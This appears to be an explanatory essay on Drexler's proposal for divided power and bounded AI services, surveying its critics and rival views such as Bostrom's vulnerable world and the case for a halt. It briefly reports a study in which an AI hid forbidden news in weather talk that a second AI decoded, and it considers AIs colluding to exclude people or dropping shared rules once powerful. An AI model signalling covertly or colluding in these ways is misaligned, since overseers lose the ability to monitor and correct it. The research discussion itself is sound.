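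People could also lose control without any AI system becoming selfish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars has to keep many of them reasonably content. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the work and the fighting, the government has much less reason to keep them content. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, because a ministry or company that insists on human workers falls behind its competitors.

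States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because they depend less on taxing their people. Many of their governments are not very accountable to the public, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government no longer needs its people's taxes. However, Norway still needs its people to run the country, and automation could remove that need too. A fair settlement between powers would not prevent this, because the change would happen within each of them.

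### Would an unchosen future be a bad one?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI calls the general danger an "evolutionary future", one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they usually won when the two groups fought over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, though nobody had decided this should happen.

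People today seem able to ignore such pressures, but Assadi thinks this could be temporary, because technology has changed too quickly for selection to catch up. The best way to organise an army or a company is soon out of date, so less efficient armies and companies survive. If technology eventually stops improving, selection will have unlimited time to remove them.

Bostrom reached a gloomier conclusion in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. He imagined that competition might gradually remove play, art and friendship, and even consciousness if unconscious machines did the same work more cheaply. He thought only a singleton could prevent this in the long run, because competitors who can escape a rule gain an advantage over those who follow it.

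Hanson accepts much of the forecast but not the remedy. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls it disturbing that our descendants will probably come to value having descendants above everything else. The only way he sees to prevent this is to stop evolution, which would require a government of the whole civilisation. He thinks such a civilisation would risk slow decay, and he does not consider stopping evolution worth it. In 1994 he had argued that a world of many poor copies need not be bad, because copies who agreed to exist presumably prefer it to not existing, and people who own property would grow richer. By Drexler's standard this could count as success, because hardly anyone alive today would be worse off.

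Assadi argues only that it would be a mistake to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future, and does not say how bad one would be. He sees three ways to avoid it: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so large that societies can ignore their competitors. Someone who thinks the first has a 30 per cent chance, the second 40 per cent if the first fails, and the third 50 per cent if both fail, should put the risk at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. If the chances were equal at each step, each would have to be about 78 per cent to reduce the risk to about 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that nothing else would work, and Assadi treats the result as a lower bound, since a world government might exist and still fail to prevent the outcome.

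### Limits at home, property and defence

A government could limit copying within its territory, which would protect income per head there as long as the country kept its land and energy. Hanson objected that without a world government or strong agreements, copying would begin elsewhere, and a ban would only delay it. The delay might do harm, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the eventual change would be more sudden. He preferred to tax copies and give the proceeds to people whose wages had fallen. He acknowledged that if each copy counts as a person, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

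Limits also change what selection favours without ending it. Overcoming Bias gives the example of a democratic world government that decides who may reproduce. Over time, the population would consist of those best at winning that government's favour. This is a good reason to write simple rules with few exceptions, such as an equal quota for everyone, though people would still compete to change them.

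Secure property is a stronger reply than it first appears. In Barnett's model, the thousandfold increase in workers and machines that halves wages also raises the rent on each acre about 500-fold, so somebody who owns a little land could live very well without working. The replicator equation also no longer applies when everything valuable has an owner and nobody can make more of it. A family that spends all its rent still has the same land a century later, and a thriftier neighbour can get it only if the family chooses to sell.

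This works only for people who already own property, so governments would have to distribute it before wages fell. Owners would also need someone to protect them. Hanson thought copies would respect property if the law let them live, trade and borrow alongside everyone else, since a society that robs one group may rob another next. That is plausible when groups are mixed and similar in strength. People who own almost everything and contribute almost nothing would be a more tempting target, and if gradual disempowerment is a real danger, their own government might take the land.

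A power's property is only as secure as its defences. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them by sea. Strong defences could similarly protect a society that wants to spend its wealth on leisure or keep its population small. Such a society might compete hard at first, then pursue its own values once it was safe.

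How long a society's defences protect it depends on how fast its rivals grow. If a society can stop an attack by spending 1 per cent as much as the attacker, and will spend a fifth of its resources on defence, it can hold out against a rival 20 times its size. A rival that starts equal and grows one percentage point a year faster will reach that size in about 300 years. One that grows 50 points faster will reach it in about six. If the rival stops growing before then, the defence could hold indefinitely, so a slower-growing society mainly has to survive the period of rapid growth.

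### Agreements on copying and on space

Rival powers could agree to limit copying everywhere. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered fishing spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved to the next one each day. The scheme was easy to enforce because anyone who took the wrong spot met the fisher who was entitled to it.

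A hidden data centre is much harder to notice than a boat, and a small violation can grow into a large one. If one thousand secret copies of a mind doubled in number every month, there would be about a billion after 20 months. But a billion copies would need a billion times the computing power of one, so inspectors could count chips and power stations instead of minds. Verifying limits on AI training would require the same inspections, and they would have to cover every country with enough chips to run many copies.

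Assadi mentions two ways to make such promises binding. Governments could deposit large sums that they would lose if they cheated, or they could jointly build machines that enforce the agreement automatically. The second idea works only if rivals can trust a machine they built together. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but accepted fake warheads as real. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material.

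Space is harder still, because most of it has no owner. Settlers who use all their resources to build more ships will claim more than settlers who stop to enjoy what they have. An agreement could divide the stars in advance, and at present nobody would lose anything by signing. But a single self-copying ship that left early might break the agreement for good. If it travelled at 10 per cent of the speed of light and had a ten-year start, a pursuer at 11 per cent would need 100 years to catch it, 11 light years from home. By then the first ship could have built a new fleet at one of the nearest stars. The signatories would therefore need to control launches, including those by private companies.

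### Services that do not reproduce

Drexler's own model suggests another reply, that selection should favour services people find useful if people keep choosing which ones to copy. A translation service doesn't try to copy itself. Its owner copies it when customers want more translation and deletes it when they don't. Farmers have bred cows in a similar way for thousands of years, and cows have become calmer and more productive.

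This is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will evolve ambitions of their own, provided that customers can tell useful services from ones that only appear useful. It answers the rest of the argument much less well, because the owners of the services would compete instead. A company that reinvests all its profits in more services will outgrow one that pays its owners, and a state that does the same will outgrow one that spends its income on pensions and parks. Perfectly obedient services would help the company and the state that reinvest grow even faster. The answer also fails if one power lets agents copy themselves, since those agents would multiply wherever they could find computers.

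| Reply | What it protects | What needs worldwide enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying inside a power | Income per head in that power | Nothing, if its territory is secure |
| Secure property | People who already own something | Nothing, if each power protects owners and can defend its borders |
| Defensive advantage | Societies that choose to grow slowly | Nothing, while defence stays cheap enough |
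| Agreement on copying | The balance between powers | Inspection of large computing centres |
| Agreement on space | Resources that nobody owns yet | Control of launches |
| Services that do not reproduce | People's choice of which AI systems spread | A ban on agents that copy themselves |

Rules about computing centres, self-copying agents and launches have to bind everyone, so they bring back part of the job that Bostrom gave to a singleton. That part could be small, because a body with authority over chips and rockets would not need to set taxes, run schools or settle most disputes, and independent powers could still differ in everything else. But it would need either enough force to stop a great power that broke the rules or a treaty that the other powers would reliably enforce together.

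How soon the powers need such rules depends on how fast anyone can grow. They would have centuries to negotiate about numbers at human rates of reproduction, but less than a decade with digital workers that double every year. The rule about launches, however, has to be in force before the first self-copying ship leaves.

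## How has the proposal been received?

Few of Drexler's readers have considered growth and competition after a settlement. In 2019, AI safety researchers concentrated on the services model and said little about whether abundance would lead rival powers to cooperate. Other readers, mostly people interested in bargaining and voluntary institutions, paid more attention to that idea. Some of them expect AI systems to have their own goals, which Drexler thinks the systems don't need.

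### Reviews of the services model

*Comprehensive AI Services*, an entry in an online reference work for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can), lists six responses to the 2019 report. All appeared on blogs or the forum LessWrong, four of them within six weeks. Shah mainly summarised the report, while Ngo and Hanson focused on particular problems, such as whether complex tasks can be divided neatly among services. Peter McCluskey, Scott Alexander and Tobias Baumann gave more general verdicts.

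McCluskey was the most favourable. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he was about 50 per cent confident that AI services, with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe. He thought the model was a partial solution that would reduce the risk of the first powerful AI conquering the world and postpone the need for a permanent solution until people had more intelligence to apply to the problem.

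McCluskey saw a parallel with Drexler's earlier work. Drexler had first described nanotechnology as machines that copy themselves. When people worried that such machines might multiply out of control, he began to recommend factories in which no single machine could copy itself, although the factories could still help build better factories. His AI services likewise allow repeated improvement without any system that improves itself. McCluskey thought nanotechnology developers would clearly prefer the factories, which were safer and had few drawbacks. He was less sure that AI developers would prefer services, because agents might be more useful.

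McCluskey gave the example of a cure for cancer. Drexler wants people to divide such a project into smaller goals and check each one. McCluskey guessed that this might delay the cure by hours or by months. He expected most people to accept the delay, but found the case "close enough to be unsettling". Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year, so about 2.5 million people could die because of a three-month delay to a complete cure.

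McCluskey also suggested two tests of the model. The first is that if Drexler was right about modular systems, a self-driving car should contain more than ten separately trained components. In 2019, McCluskey couldn't find out whether this was true. Tesla's 2024 software for city driving counts against Drexler on this test, since the company described it as a single network that replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. But the car still only drives where its passengers want to go. The second test is more useful because it concerns goals. McCluskey wrote that if developers find they must give AI systems broad goals to compete, experts should treat this as a fire alarm.

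Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, summarized the main idea as "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?" In his *Book Review* (2019), he pointed out that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built separate cars, cranes and guns. He also liked the prospect that highly capable services would exist before any dangerous agent and could help people contain it. He wrote that the argument now seemed like common sense, and he was worried that he hadn't thought of it when he read Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2014.

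Alexander still had doubts. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, requires common sense about many subjects, because there are few past cases to learn from. Drexler had replied that a system with such broad knowledge could still be a service, but Alexander wasn't sure. He also wondered whether training in simulated worlds might produce agents more easily than services, much as evolution produced people. Intelligent creatures choose what to look at and which books to read, and he didn't know how long AI could keep improving without making such choices. He expected pressure to build agents eventually, but reached no firm conclusion.

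He also misread an important point in the report. He wrote that automating every part of AI research would be an eccentric project and nobody's first choice. Drexler's case depends on people automating all of it, a few tasks at a time. OpenAI now openly plans to build an automated researcher.

Baumann, who writes about the risk of future suffering, summarised an early draft in 2017 in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*. He wrote that the ideas "have some merit" but that people should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's writing often implies. He was "fairly sceptical" of Drexler's argument that competition would leave people in charge of high-level strategy. Baumann gave no reasons for his scepticism, but one reason for it is that some chess players made their programs' moves worse.

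### Voluntary cooperation with AI systems

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, has done the most to develop the Paretotopian idea. Its book chapter *Welcome New Players* argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of many people and institutions. On this view, civilisation serves human interests to the extent that people deal with one another voluntarily and each gains by their own standards. The institute calls continued progress of this kind a "Paretotropian ascent" and wants to extend the same rules to AI systems instead of building a machine singleton.

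One of its reasons is military. A government that believes a rival's AI will soon be able to take over the world has a reason to attack first. This danger begins well before anyone builds a singleton, and it exists even if building one is impossible.

The institute takes the United States Constitution as a model. The framers limited officials' powers and let institutions check one another, accepting slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. They didn't try to design an ideal government, and the institute thinks people should be just as modest about AI and aim only to keep power divided until more intelligent successors can improve the arrangement. The Constitution did not prevent a civil war, however, so the comparison is less encouraging about peace than about tyranny.

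Drexler expects most AI systems to be services without ambitions. The institute accepts that AI may stay specialised, but it also prepares for AI "players" with many different goals of their own. It hopes each player will uphold the common rules because each is small and benefits from dealing with the others. An AI that became powerful enough to do without the others would no longer have that reason to uphold the rules.

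AI systems might also cooperate with one another in ways people can't see. The institute describes a study in which researchers gave an AI system secret bad news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, though it could discuss the weather. When it was asked about Microsoft shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI system correctly inferred that the news was bad. Isolating AI systems from one another would not stop such messages, because the information is hidden in an answer that people have allowed.

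### Cheaper bargains

Others have added negotiation tools to the argument from abundance. They often begin with the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people can bargain their way out of many conflicts if the costs of bargaining are low enough.

Suppose a noisy factory disturbs 1,000 households, each of which would pay $20 for quiet, and silencing the machines would cost $5,000. Quiet is worth $20,000 to the households in total, so a bargain should be possible. But if each household has to spend $30 worth of time negotiating, none will bother. If an AI agent could negotiate for each household at a cost of $1, each could get quiet worth $20 for $6, including $5 toward silencing the machines.

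Easier bargaining doesn't make the result fair, because who pays depends on who holds the legal rights. If the law gave households near a noisy factory a right to quiet, the factory would have to pay to stop the noise. Easier bargaining also helps rival states less, because they can already afford good negotiators. Their harder problem is that a state can break its promises once it grows stronger.

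A survey of hopeful visions of the future, posted on a forum for effective altruists in 2026, groups Paretotopia with AI-assisted bargaining and with coalitions that can defend themselves with few resources. The author thinks the three ideas support one another because abundance makes cooperation attractive, better tools make it practical, and strong defences keep it stable when somebody cheats. Cooperation would therefore depend mainly on incentives. The author contrasts this with a liberal vision in which people may leave any community they dislike, which would need courts or something similar to protect that right.

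The survey's main criticism is that the transition is underspecified. Powers might scramble for position just before abundance arrives, while AI is advancing quickly and the tools for cooperation are incomplete. Drexler's late pivot partly answers this criticism. It would give leaders a plan, but they would still have a reason to scramble. The survey's author makes the same complaint about most of the other visions, and doubts that abundance would help countries that start far behind if early leaders used their advantage to lock in their lead.

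The author also found that tools for reasoning, forecasting and negotiation would be useful in nearly all the visions, so people can work on them without first agreeing on which vision to pursue. The research organisation Forethought has published designs for such tools. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* shares Drexler's concern about concentrated power and recommends preventing autocracy after AGI to keep humanity's options open. It warns that some of its ideas might conflict with efforts to prevent human extinction.

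### A guide for frustrated readers

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade, wrote *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* because people he recommended the work to often didn't know what to do with it. He says other views of the future can feel hollow once one has absorbed Drexler's. He especially values Drexler's refusal to assume that an advanced AI will have an evolved animal's instincts, such as self-preservation.

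Cotton-Barratt calls Drexler's political approach "strategic judo", meaning that Drexler wants to change the circumstances so that powerful governments pursue good outcomes for their own reasons. He also warns that the essays are abstract and dense. He recommends reading a whole essay quickly before returning to the difficult passages, because Drexler often challenges a set of assumptions that make sense only together.

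Cotton-Barratt lists several important questions about which Drexler says little:

- When would people want agents, even if they had plenty of powerful services?
- How concentrated will the AI industry become if only a few companies can afford the largest models?
- Which effects of AI will come first?
- How could a world with such enormous abilities go badly wrong?
- Which decisions along the way could make a difference, and what technical or policy work would help?

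Drexler touches on several of these, and in one essay he sets out the order in which he expects the main capabilities to arrive. But the questions about agents and concentration are especially important because they concern the first two premises of his argument. Cotton-Barratt suggests that other people work out answers and develop their own versions of the ideas, as he has tried to do in his own essays.

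A participant in the 2019 debate complained that Drexler had ignored such questions even when people raised them. Cotton-Barratt guessed that Drexler might find them a distraction from his main message, or think others were better placed to answer them. But Drexler did answer Shah by email and, according to Ngo, agreed that a company run entirely by AI would be dangerous.

Other readers objected to the writing. Drexler had disclosed that Anthropic's Claude identified and summarised the main ideas for one overview essay, which he then steered and edited. Some readers found the result almost unreadable and said its large metaphors didn't explain how anything would work. One rejected its claim that optimisation means minimising resource use, noting that a salesman tries to maximise sales. The example is fair, but the claim makes more sense for a service with a fixed job, which does better if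 it uses less time and computing power. Drexler's compressed style makes such misunderstandings likely. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the essay was a bad place to start and changed his recommendation.

### The record on nanotechnology

The harshest complaint was about Drexler's past forecasts. According to one critic, a comparison of seven futurists' thirty-year predictions from 1995 ranked Drexler last. He had reportedly expected molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and revived cryonics patients by about now. The critic asked why anybody should trust his picture of AI when his earlier arguments had been just as persuasive and turned out badly wrong.

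Another reader replied that Drexler's 1986 book had predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, when hardly anyone else imagined one, and that he now rarely gives dates. Cotton-Barratt said he was recommending Drexler to stimulate thought, not as an authority. He added that if the predictions came true within another thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong by only a factor of two. The critic was confident that no more than one of them would.

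The record matters more for some parts of the proposal than for others. Whether a translation service needs long-term goals doesn't depend on when molecular factories are built. But Drexler's case for cooperation relies on leaders expecting enormous production soon enough to affect their decisions, and his security plan relies on the new factories to build defences. If the factories came thirty years later than he expects, rival powers would have advanced AI without that reason to cooperate or those defences.

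Some readers have found the work immediately useful. One recommended it to a researcher who was trying to control AI by dividing its work into separate tasks. The same reader said that an essay by Drexler on why AI systems don't want anything had changed his view of the danger from AI more than anything else since ChatGPT.

It is harder to tell whether governments have taken up the proposal. None of the six listed responses comes from a government or a security studies journal, although the list predates Drexler's strategic essays. He works at RAND Europe, which advises governments, and the 2026 talks between the United States and China resemble the early part of his late pivot. But both countries had their own reasons to discuss dangerous technology, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them.

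### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some people who share Drexler's fears conclude that the world can't safely leave power divided. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would destroy any civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation is unusually well organised.

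One kind of black ball is a cheap weapon that small groups could use, and this possibility led Bostrom to consider close surveillance and an authority above the states. Another is a weapon that lets a state safely destroy its rival's forces by striking first. If two states had such a weapon, either might attack out of fear even if neither wanted anything the other had, so abundance would not protect them.

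A simple calculation (not Bostrom's) shows why he worries about divided power. Suppose ten independent powers each have a one-in-1,000 chance every year of failing to stop a catastrophic attack. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. With a single world authority that had the same failure rate, it would be less than 10 per cent. But if that authority also had a one-in-100 chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of tyranny within the century would be about 63 per cent. The choice between divided power and a single authority therefore depends on risks that nobody can measure.

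Drexler replies that AI can prepare defences against such inventions in advance. But for some of them, the only defence may be to stop anyone from making the weapon. Drexler implicitly accepts this for engineered viruses by proposing to monitor gene synthesis everywhere, which comes close to the surveillance Bostrom describes. He and Bostrom differ mainly over whether an authority must also be able to overrule a great power that refuses to take part.

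### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building systems smarter than people at everything. They believe that nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers intend. On this view, it makes little difference whether one company or ten build superintelligence, because none would control what it had built. Several such systems might restrain one another, but they could also make a deal that excluded people.

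This position contradicts Drexler's first premise, that people can have advanced AI as bounded services. If he is right, most of the case for a halt disappears, but if he is wrong, distributing AI among many powers only increases the number of places where a disaster could start. McCluskey's estimate of about 50 per cent falls between the two positions and is still alarming enough to make a halt worth considering.

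Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban under which inspectors would monitor any group of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban. These inspections would be far more intrusive than checks on training runs that use thousands of chips, because a data centre with 10,000 chips could supply 1,250 groups of eight. A halt would also delay the secure software and other defences that Drexler hopes AI will provide, though it would give governments more time to learn how to inspect one another.

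Many people who worry about AI reject the plan. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, reports that more mainstream safety organisations think such policies are impossible to carry out and that trying would wreck the world economy. Alexander, who had been undecided about Drexler in 2019, recommended the book to general readers but was much less certain of its main claim.
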